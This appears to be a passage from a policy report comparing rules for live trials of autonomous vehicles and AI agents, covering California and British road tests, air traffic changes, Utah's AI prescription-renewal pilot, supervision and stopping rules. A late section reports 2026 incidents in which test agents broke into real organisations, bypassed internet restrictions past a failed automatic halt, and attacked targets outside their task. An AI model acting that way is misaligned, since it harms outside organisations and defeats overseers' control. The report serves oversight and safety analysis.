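California has some of the most detailed rules for road tests of autonomous vehicles. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles approved the current version on 28 April 2026 and announced it in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). A manufacturer must first get a permit to test with a driver, and must keep that permit for as long as it tests without a driver.

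For the first permit, the California DMV's *Order to Adopt* requires a safety case covering the vehicle, its software, cybersecurity and operations. The manufacturer must already have tested the vehicle in controlled conditions that resemble the roads it will use. It must also show that it could pay $5 million in damages for injuries, deaths or property damage. An employee, contractor or other person authorised by the manufacturer must sit in the driver's seat, watch the road and be able to take control immediately. Members of the public may ride along, but the manufacturer may not charge them.

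Test drivers need a recent clean driving record and training in the system's limits and in recovering from dangerous situations. The limits on working hours apply only to drivers of heavy test trucks. SAE J3018, a voluntary guide from the engineering association SAE International, gives more detailed advice on choosing, training and managing test drivers. Attention matters as much as skill. In the fatal 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, the test driver was looking away from the road.

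To get the driverless permit, a car manufacturer must first complete 50,000 miles in autonomous mode with a test driver, on public roads throughout the area and conditions in which it plans to operate. The requirement is 10,000 miles for a low-speed vehicle and 500,000 for a heavy truck, of which up to 400,000 may be driven outside California. The manufacturer reports its mileage, system failures, collisions and certain braking events to the DMV, but the regulation does not set a failure rate that would rule out a permit. Fifty thousand miles, which an average American motorist drives in about four years, is enough to reveal common faults but not to measure the rate of rare, severe crashes.

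The manufacturer must also certify that it can monitor the vehicle over a redundant communications network. Remote staff may send the vehicle guidance or, with a licence and training, drive it. To test in a new area, on a new type of road or at a maximum speed more than 15 miles per hour higher, the manufacturer has to apply again and complete more supervised miles. A similar rule would be useful for trials of AI agents, because their earlier results may not carry over to new conditions.

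Commercial operation requires a further stage. Before applying to deploy its vehicles, a manufacturer must test cars for 50,000 miles in each phase and heavy vehicles for 500,000 (Fredly 2026, *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles*). Robotaxi companies must also meet separate requirements from the California Public Utilities Commission, which the new rules left unchanged, according to Inside Global Tech.

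Several of the driverless conditions protect people outside the vehicle. The manufacturer must give local authorities a list of the roads, dates and times of testing. It must answer emergency officials' calls within 30 seconds and direct its vehicles away from an emergency within two minutes of an official's warning. It must also give firefighters and police instructions for approaching, disabling and moving the vehicle. But nobody has to ask other road users for consent, and the manufacturer only has to tell even its passengers how it will use their personal data.

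Manufacturers send the DMV the same crash reports they file with the federal road-safety regulator. Each month, they also report system failures that made a test driver take over and driverless vehicles that got stuck in a traffic lane. They must include a failure even if a simulation suggests that it would not have caused a crash, so a company cannot use its own simulator to justify leaving failures out. The rule covers only takeovers in response to a system failure, so the monthly figures may omit takeovers that a driver makes as a precaution.

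### The British code and driverless pilots

Britain relies much less on permits for tests with a safety driver. The 2023 text of the Department for Transport's *Code of Practice* allows a trial of any level of automation on any road if the vehicle is roadworthy and insured and a driver or operator, who may be outside the vehicle, is ready to take control. The UK government's *Trialling automated vehicle technologies in public* (2019) records an update in June 2026 that simplified and clarified the requirements for safety drivers.

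Under the British code, the organiser should write a safety case, publish a shortened version of it, and talk to the police and road authorities before the trial. The law does not require these steps, but a court may consider a failure to follow the code when deciding who is liable. No official has to approve the safety case before the vehicle goes out. The British system therefore depends more on the organiser's judgement and the threat of liability than California's does.

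PAS 1881 gives organisers a specification for the safety case. The British Standards Institution (BSI) published the current edition, *Assuring the operational safety of automated vehicle testing and trials*, on 16 March 2026. BSI's summary, *PAS 1881:2026 Assuring the Operational Safety of Automated Vehicles* (2026), gives the aim as reducing risks "as low as reasonably practicable", which means the organiser should keep reducing risk until further measures would cost far more than they are worth. BSI explains that the specification applies to trials in which a safety driver or operator inside the vehicle watches continuously and can intervene. The code also allows trials under remote supervision, but PAS 1881 does not cover them.

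A separate scheme covers services without a safety driver. The law firm Burges Salmon, in its summary *The new GB self-driving pilot scheme and automated passenger service pilot guidance*, calls it the first lawful route for such services in Britain. Under the Department for Transport's *Self-driving vehicle pilot scheme* (2026), an operator usually needs an order exempting the vehicle from particular road-vehicle rules, such as the ban on leaving a vehicle unattended. The government must also list the vehicle as capable of driving itself safely.

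The safety case must show that the vehicle is free from unreasonable risk and at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. Assessors review the documents, may ask for a demonstration, and inspect how the operator detects and handles problems on the road. Remote staff may only advise the vehicle, whereas in California they can also steer and brake it. Operators must report a collision or other safety-relevant event within 24 hours of learning of it and send a fuller report within 30 days. For cybersecurity incidents affecting the vehicle, the first report is due within 72 hours.

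A passenger service needs a further permit, under regulations that came into force on 15 May 2026. Digital Policy Alert's *Department for Transport published government response to consultation on automated passenger services* reports that a permit can last up to five years, and that safety drivers must hold a taxi or private hire licence during the pilot period. The UK government's *Automated passenger service permits* (2026) explains that if the service resembles a taxi or private hire service, each local licensing authority in the area must agree. Local authorities can therefore veto driverless taxis, a power they do not have over ordinary trials under the code.

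### The UN rules on automated driving

The UN's vehicle-regulation forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving on 24 June 2026. CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reports that the forum added identical requirements to two international agreements. Countries in the 1958 agreement accept one another's vehicle approvals, but the 1998 agreement, which the United States, Canada and China use, has no such provision.

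The version under the older 1958 agreement is UN Regulation No. 185, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), and covers cars, buses, trucks and some light vehicles. An official told AFP that he expected the rules to take effect in January 2027, whereas UN News (2026) gave a date about a month after adoption. January is more plausible for Regulation No. 185, because countries in the 1958 agreement have about six months to object to a new regulation.

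The UN rules concern market approval and do not authorise any particular trial, but they affect trials because manufacturers must support their claims with real-world tests as well as simulation and track tests. UN News reports that the automated system must drive at least as well as a competent human. A session report on GlobalAutoRegs describes a draft that relied more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in use than on tests with a fixed pass mark. The British pilot scheme for driverless services already uses the draft text to assess applications, before the UN rules take effect.

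### Changes to live air traffic control

Air traffic control rules apply to any change in the people, procedures or equipment that provide the service, and there is no special permit for AI trials. An agent that gave live instructions to pilots would be such a change, even in a trial lasting one afternoon in one block of airspace. The main law is EU Regulation 2017/373, and Britain kept its own version after leaving the EU.

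The service provider tells its regulator about the planned change, and the regulator decides whether to review it based on the risk. If the regulator reviews it, the provider must wait for approval before starting. With or without a review, the provider carries out a safety assessment in which it identifies hazards, analyses the risks, sets measurable safety criteria and explains how it will check that the service stays within them. The assessment must cover the move to the new arrangement as well as normal operation, because controllers may be most likely to make mistakes while responsibility is passing to or from the agent.

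If the provider's criteria are met, the service should be at least as safe after the change as before. The provider may accept a temporary reduction in safety if it can argue that a later improvement will make up for it. That exception could help an AI trial, since trials are run to learn things that will improve the service later. But the total risk must still be acceptable, and future benefits are hard to prove before the trial has produced results.

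If the agent runs in shadow mode, the safety assessment has much less to cover. Project Bluebird, a British research partnership, plans a shadow trial. The provider would still need to show that the data connection could not disturb the live system.

AI-specific guidance is less settled. Keane and colleagues report that the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), the UK Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) and the US Federal Aviation Administration have issued draft guidance that goes beyond ordinary software checks. EASA distinguishes AI that assists people (Level 1), AI that works with them as a team (Level 2) and advanced automation that may run partly or fully unsupervised (Level 3). Keane and colleagues place their research agents between Levels 2 and 3 because the agents choose and carry out actions, but a person can override them. The EASA paper they follow covers only Levels 1 and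 2. They expect the CAA's guidance to develop similarly.

Human controllers supervise the airspace during a trial, and the ordinary duty to report incidents still applies. Staff and organisations each generally have 72 hours to report. The duty covers near-misses, such as two aircraft passing closer than the rules allow, so a trial of an air traffic agent could produce useful safety data without a collision or an injury.

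### Bystanders, comparisons and office agents

| | US medical device | California road test | British road test | Air traffic change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must agree | Ethics board, plus the FDA for significant risk | DMV | Nobody if a safety driver is ready; the government for a driverless pilot | The regulator, if it reviews the change |
| Main evidence | Trial plan and risk analysis | Safety case, and test miles before driverless tests | Safety case | Safety assessment |
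| Who supervises | Clinical investigators | Test driver, later remote staff | Safety driver, or the operator's staff in a pilot | Human controllers |
| What developers or operators report | Serious unexpected harm | Crashes, system failures and stuck vehicles | Incidents to the police; safety events within 24 hours in a pilot | Incidents and near-misses |
| Must the evidence cover bystanders? | No general duty | Yes | Yes | Yes |
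| Comparison with existing practice | No general requirement | No | Only in the driverless pilot | Yes |

Medicine has the strongest protection for participants, who have the trial explained to them and can refuse to join, but it does much less for bystanders. The US device rule defines a "subject" as someone on whom researchers use the device or who serves as a control, and the trial plan must analyse the increased risks to subjects. That analysis would not cover the danger that an over-sedated patient poses to other road users. A careful ethics board might raise the problem, but the regulation does not clearly require it to.

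In road and air traffic, by contrast, nearly everyone at risk is a bystander, and nobody could obtain consent from every pedestrian or airline passenger. The rules therefore try to limit the danger itself. This makes the choice of safety test more important, because people who object cannot opt out.

California's "unreasonable risk" test does not require manufacturers to show that their vehicles are as safe as a human driver, so it leaves companies about as much freedom over rates of harm as Article 60 of the EU AI Act does. Rules that require a comparison with existing practice limit that freedom. The air traffic rule limits it most because the provider must compare the whole service, including the human controllers who work with the agent, before and after the change. This can reveal harm that a test of the agent alone would miss, for example when controllers become slower to notice a conflict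 because they expect the agent to handle it.

These sector rules also do not cover most of the office and web agents outside the EU AI Act's high-risk categories. Their owners do not have to get a testing permit, write a safety case or compare the agent with the staff who previously did the work.

Air traffic control is a partial exception, because its rule depends on what changes in the service rather than on the type of product. If a coding agent changed the software that controllers use, the provider would have to assess the change before putting it into operation, even if the agent never spoke to a pilot. A hospital could apply the same test to a booking agent by asking what might happen to patients when the agent gets an appointment wrong, but no US device-trial rule requires this.

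## Staging, supervising and stopping a trial

Laws and sector rules leave many practical decisions to a trial's organisers, including how much the agent may do on its first day and how closely someone checks it. Organisers usually start with close supervision and relax it as evidence accumulates. Each time they relax it, they expose people to more risk, but they also learn something about the agent that they could not see under closer supervision.

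### From shadow mode to sampled review

The first stage is usually shadow mode, which risks little except patients' privacy. The clinic learns how often the agent disagrees with clinicians and whether the software can read real records, but not how patients respond to the agent's questions.

In the next stage, the agent talks to the patient and prepares each renewal, but a clinician must approve it before it goes to the pharmacy. The clinician may still approve a bad renewal, and the conversation can do harm before there is anything to approve, for example if a patient mentions chest pain and the agent keeps asking about allergies.

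This stage shows how whole cases unfold, but the number of injuries depends on both the agent and the clinician. Suppose the clinician blocks five dangerous prescription renewals in 1,000 and the trial records no injuries. The agent alone would have sent all five to the pharmacy. Organisers therefore need to count blocked actions as well as injuries.

Once the agent has done well enough, its actions can take effect immediately, with a clinician reviewing every one soon afterwards. The risk then depends on how long the review is delayed. If the agent renews 50 prescriptions a day and the clinician reviews them two days later, a repeated mistake could affect about 100 patients before anyone sees the first case. This stage also gives the clinic its first direct evidence of what happens when nobody corrects the agent's actions before they take effect.

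In the last stage, clinicians review only a sample. If they check a random 10 percent, they will not see about nine in ten harmful renewals. This stage covers more cases, so it can reveal rare faults, but only if the clinic hears about complaints, pharmacists' queries and hospital admissions. A clinic can use a random sample to get a fair estimate of common errors and also check every renewal of a dangerous drug, which is a better way to find the worst errors.

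The organiser should decide in advance what would justify each move to lighter supervision. Completing a set number of cases is not enough by itself, because those cases may have gone badly. The organiser should also state in the plan when supervision becomes stricter again, such as after a software update or when the clinic adds a new type of drug. California applies the same idea to driverless cars by requiring more supervised miles before a company tests in a new area.

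### Limits on what the agent can do

Supervision works better if the agent can do only limited damage between checks. The simplest way to limit damage is to restrict which patients, drugs, streets or accounts the agent may deal with. A narrower scope makes a trial safer but less informative. For example, a trial that covers only hay-fever sprays provides little evidence about how the agent would handle blood thinners.

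An agent that can spend money needs a limit on its total spending as well as on each payment. An agent limited to £50 per payment could still spend £50,000 by making 1,000 payments. A limit on actions per hour similarly restricts agents that send messages or change records, and it gives the supervisor time to notice a problem.

Permissions determine which systems the agent can reach. An instruction not to renew opioids is a weak safeguard if the agent's account allows it to renew them, because the agent may misread the instruction or an attacker may persuade it to make an exception. It is safer for the pharmacy connection to reject every opioid request from the agent. The agent should also have its own account, so that staff can close it without locking themselves out and can tell its actions from theirs in the logs.

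Adding a delay can make some actions reversible. A clinic can hold each renewal for an hour, a bank can hold a payment overnight, and a company can keep deleted files for a month. These measures help only if someone checks the actions during the delay and the reversal works. An organiser should therefore test the reversal before the trial starts, by restoring a deleted file or cancelling a test payment. A delay can't stop a test car from hitting someone, so trials of machines depend more on limits on speed, place and weather.

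### How Utah's prescription pilot works

Utah's renewal pilot is the best-documented example of staging with a software agent. Its terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025 despite its title. The agreement starts with human approval and has no shadow stage. In its application, Doctronic relied on an earlier study of a different task, in which its AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2 percent of 500 urgent-care cases.

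A patient first proves their identity and photographs the label or bottle of their current medicine. The system checks the details against US prescription records held by Surescripts, a network. It then asks about the patient's condition, side effects, allergies, other medicines, recent illnesses and laboratory tests. If everything fits the clinical guidelines, it can renew the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. It may not start a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance. A patient can have only a limited number of renewals before seeing a clinician.

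The system must pass a case to a physician if the records conflict, the case is complex or the patient may be having complications from the drug. Patients can ask for a physician at any point. Pharmacists can see that a renewal came from an AI system and can refer it to one of Doctronic's physicians. If the system cannot identify the patient or read the label, it gives the patient only an email address for technical support, which may not be enough help for someone who has nearly run out of tablets.

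Many of the pilot's 192 drugs are low-risk, such as vitamins and allergy tablets, but the list also includes the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban, several antidepressants, and flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats that can itself cause dangerous heart rhythms. Wrongly refusing drugs like these can also do harm, since a patient who goes without apixaban for a week has a higher risk of a stroke.

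| Phase | Patients | Physicians' review | Measures added |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy | Approval rate, agreement with physicians, successful transmission |
| Two | Next 1,000 | Every decision, afterwards | How often patients and pharmacists ask for a physician |
| Three | Everyone after that | 5 to 10 percent of renewals each month | Patient satisfaction, time taken |

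The agreement sets the number for the first phase at 250 patients across the whole pilot. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, citing Politico, instead reports that physicians review the first 250 prescriptions in each class of medication, but the agreement is the better authority.

The difference matters for safety because, under the agreement, physicians may see very few patients on blood thinners before phase two begins. The version in the press would require physicians to approve 250 prescriptions in advance for each of the nine drug classes, including blood thinners, for a total of 2,250. Under the agreement, if 2 percent of the first 250 patients take a blood thinner, physicians will have checked five such patients before phase two.

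The sources also differ on phase two. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the company will sample 10 percent of cases in that phase, but the agreement requires physicians to review every decision for the next 1,000 patients. The agreement sets no deadline for those reviews, so a physician could review a renewal after the patient had taken most of the tablets. State officials have since written, however, that the review must come soon after the prescription.

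The agreement also names measures without setting pass marks. For instance, it requires Doctronic to report how often physicians agree with the AI, but it doesn't set a rate for moving to the next phase or for stopping the trial. In April 2026 the state added that Doctronic must demonstrate "consistent safety" before phase two. This is better than moving on automatically after 250 patients, but two officials could still reach different decisions from the same results.

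The agreement also doesn't require Doctronic to repeat phase one when it changes the software. The company plans to update the software regularly and use clinical outcomes to train the AI further, so the version in phase three could differ considerably from the one physicians checked in phase one. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* cites a similar warning from Michelle Mello, a health-law scholar at Stanford, that developers may make significant changes after adoption with less scrutiny than at the start.

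Doctronic also uses a language model to review every conversation for errors. This helps cover the cases that physicians don't sample, but the second model may miss errors for the same reasons the first made them.

### The pilot's first results

Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy published an update about three months after the launch, on its page *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. Doctronic had rated the risk of each disagreement between its system and a physician, and rated none higher than "minor-to-moderate". Outside testers who tried to manipulate the system had found possible weaknesses, but the office judged that the safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

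A state data sheet on the first five months came out in May. According to TechTarget, the AI recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases and passed the other 28 percent to a physician. The reviewing physician agreed with 91 percent of the recommendations to renew and wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, for the other 9 percent. The physician considered 69 percent of the AI's referrals appropriate and 31 percent overcautious.

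Fierce Healthcare also reports that at least one of two physicians found the renewal appropriate in 97 percent of cases, but the agreement rate is 91 percent. The second physician reviewed a renewal only when the first questioned it, so counting either physician's approval can only raise the figure and cannot catch renewals that the first approved by mistake.

In 100 typical requests, the AI would recommend 72 renewals. The first physician would accept about 66 and question the other six or so. The second physician would accept about four of those six, leaving roughly two renewals that neither physician found appropriate on the information available. In phase one, those two would need further checks before going to the pharmacy. In phase two, they would go to the pharmacy without those checks, and a physician would find out afterwards.

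*Healthcare AI*, an undated slide deck that Utah's AI office prepared for the medical board, puts the result more favourably, reporting that clinicians agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other. This is encouraging, since physicians often differ over borderline cases. But the reviewing physicians worked for Doctronic, and they judged each case on the information that the AI had collected. If the AI failed to ask about a recent fall, the physician might not know about it.

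Agreement between the AI and a physician also doesn't show what happened to the patient. Utah's agreement requires Doctronic to report harm from a renewal only if the company learns of it. A patient who develops internal bleeding will probably go to a hospital, where staff may not know that an AI system renewed the prescription.

Doctronic thinks the overcautious referrals can be improved. Its co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals. That could spare patients delays, but it would also change the balance of errors that physicians had been measuring. The state's office has said it is in no hurry for the system to become less cautious.

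### The medical board's call for suspension

The sharpest criticism came from the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026), which wrote on 20 April 2026 to recommend suspending the pilot immediately. The board complained that it had heard about the agreement only after the system was live. It also argued that renewals are more than routine paperwork, because each one is a chance to adjust the dose, look for side effects and ask whether the patient still needs the drug. The board warned that without that check, patients might stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

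The state refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), officials said the pilot was already operating at the standard of care because a licensed physician was still reviewing every renewal before it went to a pharmacy. They added that medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch, and that the state could change or cancel the pilot if it missed its safety benchmarks. They also noted that 11 of the board's 14 members had signed the letter, and objected that the board should have agreed on it at a public meeting.

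The state's main argument is persuasive for phase one. If physicians check every renewal properly, the immediate danger is small, and suspension would stop the state from learning how the system performs. But in phase two, renewals go out before anyone has checked them, so the argument no longer applies. The promise to cancel if the pilot misses its benchmarks is also hard to assess, because the agreement sets no pass marks.

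According to the Utah Medical Board's *Meeting Minutes* (2026), the members present on 21 May, including two who had not signed the letter, voted unanimously to ratify it. They also voted to meet with the AI office about how to regulate such pilots. In June the American College of Physicians (2026), which represents specialists in internal medicine, wrote to the board urging strong safeguards and continued oversight by physicians.

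The state kept the pilot running but changed it. Slides from the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy list outside validation of Doctronic's data, stricter requirements on health records and continuity of care, clearer terms on liability, and the removal of one drug. That removal may explain why Fierce Healthcare counts 191 drugs. In its *Policy Memorandum* (2026) of 6 May, the office had also considered whether to require access to each patient's existing health record.

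Seven months after the launch, the pilot was still in phase one. By then the office had started an independent review and set up a working group with the board, according to Fierce Healthcare. The review matters because the published agreement rates came from the company's own physicians. The first 12 months of the agreement, counted from the signatures, ended in October 2026, though the state could extend the agreement.

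Utah has applied some of the lessons to newer pilots. In October 2026 the state approved a second renewal system, from August AI. FOX 13's *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* reports that the system will begin with the lower-risk drugs on a list of about 148, and that outside evaluators will assess it. Physicians or other prescribers will again approve renewals in advance at first and review them afterwards in later phases, according to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026). In KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026), Zach Boyd, who directs the AI office, linked the extra expertise to ensuring that pilots are done well.

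### Who may stop a trial, and what should trigger a halt

Utah's medical board could recommend halting Doctronic's prescription-renewal pilot but could not order a halt. Under the agreement, either the state office or Doctronic can end the pilot at any time, for any reason. If Doctronic breaks the terms, the office can first ask for more detailed reports and a plan to fix the problem. Ending the agreement removes the company's protection from enforcement, so Doctronic could not lawfully keep renewing prescriptions in the same way.

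In a US medical device trial, the developer, the ethics board and the FDA can each stop the research. If the developer decides that an unexpected harmful effect poses an unreasonable risk to participants, it must end the affected parts of the trial within five working days of that decision and within 15 working days of first hearing about the effect. Participants can withdraw but cannot stop the trial for others. Bystanders usually have no formal role, although they may complain to a regulator if they know about the trial.

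Anyone supervising the agent should be able to stop it without asking permission. A nurse who sees it recommend a fatal dose, for example, should not have to find a manager first. After a serious incident, only someone outside the project team should be able to approve a restart, because the team may be under pressure to finish the trial on time.

Large medical trials often have an independent data monitoring committee, usually made up of clinicians and statisticians with no stake in the result. The committee sees the results as they accumulate and advises the organiser to continue, change or stop the trial. The researchers treating patients do not see these results. Many committees compare the results with numerical boundaries fixed beforehand. The Utah agreement does not provide for such a committee, so employees of the company that wants to expand the service see the data first.

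A trial should halt for serious harm, but also for earlier warning signs, because waiting for harm makes the trial more dangerous than necessary. The prescription trial could pause if physicians block three renewals for the same reason in a week, or if the agent tries to renew a drug outside its list. A trial should also stop when it can't be supervised, such as when the logs fail or the reviewing physician is ill, because nobody would know if the agent made a mistake.

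Stopping also needs a plan, because an abrupt halt can itself cause harm. A driverless car that brakes in a fast lane may cause a crash. If the prescription agent stops on a Friday afternoon, dozens of patients may run out of medicine before Monday. The clinic needs enough staff to take over, a list of unfinished cases and a way to cancel actions the agent has queued. It should cut off the agent's access from outside, so that the halt does not depend on the agent's software working correctly.

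Incident reports let other people check these decisions. Utah requires monthly reports on accepted and refused renewals, physicians' reviews and complaints, and a final report within 30 days of the trial's end. The agreement sets no shorter deadline for reporting a patient's injury, whereas operators in Britain's driverless pilots must report a collision within 24 hours. A useful report also records near-misses, the software version, the agent's log and what the supervisor could see. Without these details, investigators may be unable to tell whether an incident happened because the agent was faulty or the supervisor was tired.

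### Why supervisors stop noticing errors

People are bad at watching for rare events. In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth asked volunteers to watch a pointer move around a blank clock face for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They missed noticeably more of the jumps after the first half hour.

Rarity makes the problem worse even when people are not tired. Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered images. The volunteers missed 7 percent of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30 percent when only 1 percent did. They were not physicians checking prescriptions, so the numbers do not transfer directly to a clinic, but the same effect could add to clinicians' automation bias.

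As the agent improves during a staged trial, its supervisor sees fewer errors and gets less practice at finding them. In Utah, physicians questioned roughly one in 11 recommendations, which is frequent enough to keep most people alert. If the rate fell to one in 1,000, a physician might approve renewals for days without finding a reason to object.

Workload also affects how carefully a reviewer can check each case. A physician who reviews 120 prescription renewals an hour has 30 seconds for each one, barely enough time to read the drug list and the patient's answers. The trial's records may still show that a physician approved every renewal. An organiser can detect rushed reviews by recording how long reviewers spend on each case, and can limit how many cases they review per hour.

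Airport security managers keep their staff attentive by inserting artificial images of weapons into X-ray scans and measuring how many they find. A clinic could test its supervising physicians in the same way, using invented renewals that contain known errors, provided that none can reach a pharmacy. It could also ask physicians to write down their own decision before they see the agent's recommendation. This takes longer, but it prevents the agent's answer from influencing theirs and so makes their rate of agreement with the agent more meaningful.

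### The 2018 crash in Tempe

The best-known failure of human supervision in a live trial happened in Tempe, Arizona, on the night of 18 March 2018. An Uber test car in autonomous mode, with a test driver in the driver's seat, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road.

The US National Transportation Safety Board (2019), in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, found that the car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software never identified her as a pedestrian, partly because its designers had not allowed for people crossing away from a crosswalk. Uber had also programmed the car to wait one second before reacting to an emergency, to avoid braking for false alarms. It had switched off the manufacturer's emergency braking while the test system was driving, and relied on the driver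 to intervene.

The driver was watching her phone. She looked down about six seconds before the crash and looked up about one second before it. The investigators named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause, but they also blamed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of test drivers and lack of measures against complacency. Uber had cut the crew from two people to one a few months earlier. Cameras in the car recorded the driver, but managers rarely checked the recordings.

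A person in the seat was therefore not enough to make the trial safe. Uber had removed several automatic protections because it expected the driver to replace them, and had then made the driver's job harder by taking away the second crew member. A clinic could create the same problem by dropping its automatic checks for drug interactions because a physician approves each renewal.

Investigators also criticised Arizona's oversight of vehicle testing. The governor suspended Uber's tests after the crash. When Uber returned to public roads, in Pittsburgh in December 2018, it put two employees in each car and monitored drivers' attention more closely. It also left the manufacturer's emergency braking on and removed the one-second delay. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, which had designed the system of supervision, but the driver supervising the car pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

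### Agents that acted outside their tests in 2026

Several incidents in 2026 began as laboratory work but affected real organisations. AI companies had been testing or training agents in environments they believed were closed. These were not live trials, and nobody had asked the outside organisations for consent.

In July, agents in one of OpenAI's security tests broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test would score them.

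The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face, the victim, disclosed it on 16 July, but OpenAI, the organiser, found only on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out. A supervisor cannot stop an agent if nobody knows what it is doing. OpenAI later paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks.

Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs of its agents. On 30 July it disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during tests dating back to April, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). The company had set up the tests incorrectly. Harmful software from one of the models ran on 15 systems. Anthropic stopped its external security tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

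In a review of that size, checking only a sample of the runs could easily miss rare faults. If each of the three break-ins had been confined to a single, separate run, a reviewer who checked a random 10 percent of the runs would have had about a 73 percent chance (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9) of missing all three. Automatic alerts for any contact with an outside system would be much more useful for detecting this kind of fault, as long as the agent could not interfere with them.

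The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, found that some agents go beyond their assignment without being asked to. In its tests, an early version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attacked simulated targets outside its task in 29.2 percent of runs, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). The older GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3 percent. OpenAI's misuse filters were switched off, so ordinary users would probably see this less often. Still, telling an agent what is out of scope does not reliably keep it in scope, and in these runs the closed simulation prevented damage.

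In another OpenAI incident, on 20 September, an agent in a training run got around a restriction on internet access and contacted an outside chatbot, as the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). An automatic halt failed, and OpenAI then stopped the run. By 25 September it had announced a much wider pause, covering other training, testing and use of its most capable models with tools. It said it would resume training only once it was confident in additional safeguards.

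An automatic halt is software and can fail, so organisers need to test it under realistic conditions before they depend on it. They also need a second way to stop the agent that does not share the first one's weaknesses, such as a separate team that can disconnect the network. For the prescription agent, the equivalent would be a pharmacy that can block every renewal from the agent's account, even if the clinic's stop button fails.

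## Choosing the practice an agent is compared with

Stopping rules limit the harm an agent can do during a trial, but whether the agent did well enough to continue depends on the practice it is compared with. An agent that harms 5 patients in every 10,000 prescription requests may be safer than a clinic's present service but more dangerous than a careful doctor. Organisers should choose the comparison before the trial starts, because anyone choosing afterwards can probably find one that favours the agent.

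### Six possible comparisons

Suppose ten clinicians renew prescriptions at a clinic. Eight are careful and harm 2 patients per 10,000 requests. The other two are always in a hurry and harm 12 per 10,000, and they handle half of all requests. The clinic's overall rate is therefore (2 + 12)/2 = 7 per 10,000. The average of the ten clinicians' rates is lower, (8 × 2 + 2 × 12)/10 = 4 per 10,000, because each clinician has equal weight regardless of how many requests they handle.

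The table adds three more invented rates and compares each with an agent's rate of 5 patients harmed per 10,000 requests. The non-inferiority margin is zero.

| Reference practice | In this example | Patients harmed per 10,000 requests | Does the agent pass? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing practice as it is | All requests the clinic handles now | 7 | Yes |
| Practice as professional rules say it should be | Every required check, every time | 1 | No |
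| Average worker | All ten clinicians, counted equally | 4 | No |
| Careful and competent worker | One of the eight careful clinicians | 2 | No |
| Best available alternative | A pharmacist the clinic could hire for the same money | 3 | No |
| No service | Patients go without their tablets | 20 | Yes |

Existing practice is usually the best guide to what a trial changes for patients, as long as the organisers measure it on the work that the agent will take over. If the clinic gave the agent only requests that careful clinicians handle now, the rate for those patients would rise from 2 to 5, even though the agent's rate is lower than the clinic's overall rate.

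Looking up professional rules is easier than measuring error rates. But if nobody follows every rule, the number of patients who would still be harmed if everyone did, shown as 1 in the table, can only be estimated. Comparing the agent with no service is fair only for patients who would otherwise go without their tablets. Developers may be tempted to use this comparison because almost any agent looks safe beside no service.

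### Careful and competent drivers

Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* sets the comparison for self-driving vehicles in law. It requires the government to prepare a statement of safety principles aimed at ensuring that authorised vehicles are at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and that road safety in Great Britain is better than it would be without them. The government cannot authorise any vehicle under the Act until Parliament has approved the statement.

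The Law Commissions, which advise on legal reform, had earlier consulted on three standards: a competent and careful driver, a driver who never causes an accident through their own fault, and the average driver. All respondents wanted self-driving vehicles to be safer than human drivers in general, but disagreed about how much safer. The Department for Transport's *Automated Vehicles* (2026), a consultation paper with a draft of the principles, proposes the careful and competent driver as the minimum. The department argues that nobody has defined a measurable higher standard, and that a stricter British rule would go beyond the UN rules and delay any safety benefits.

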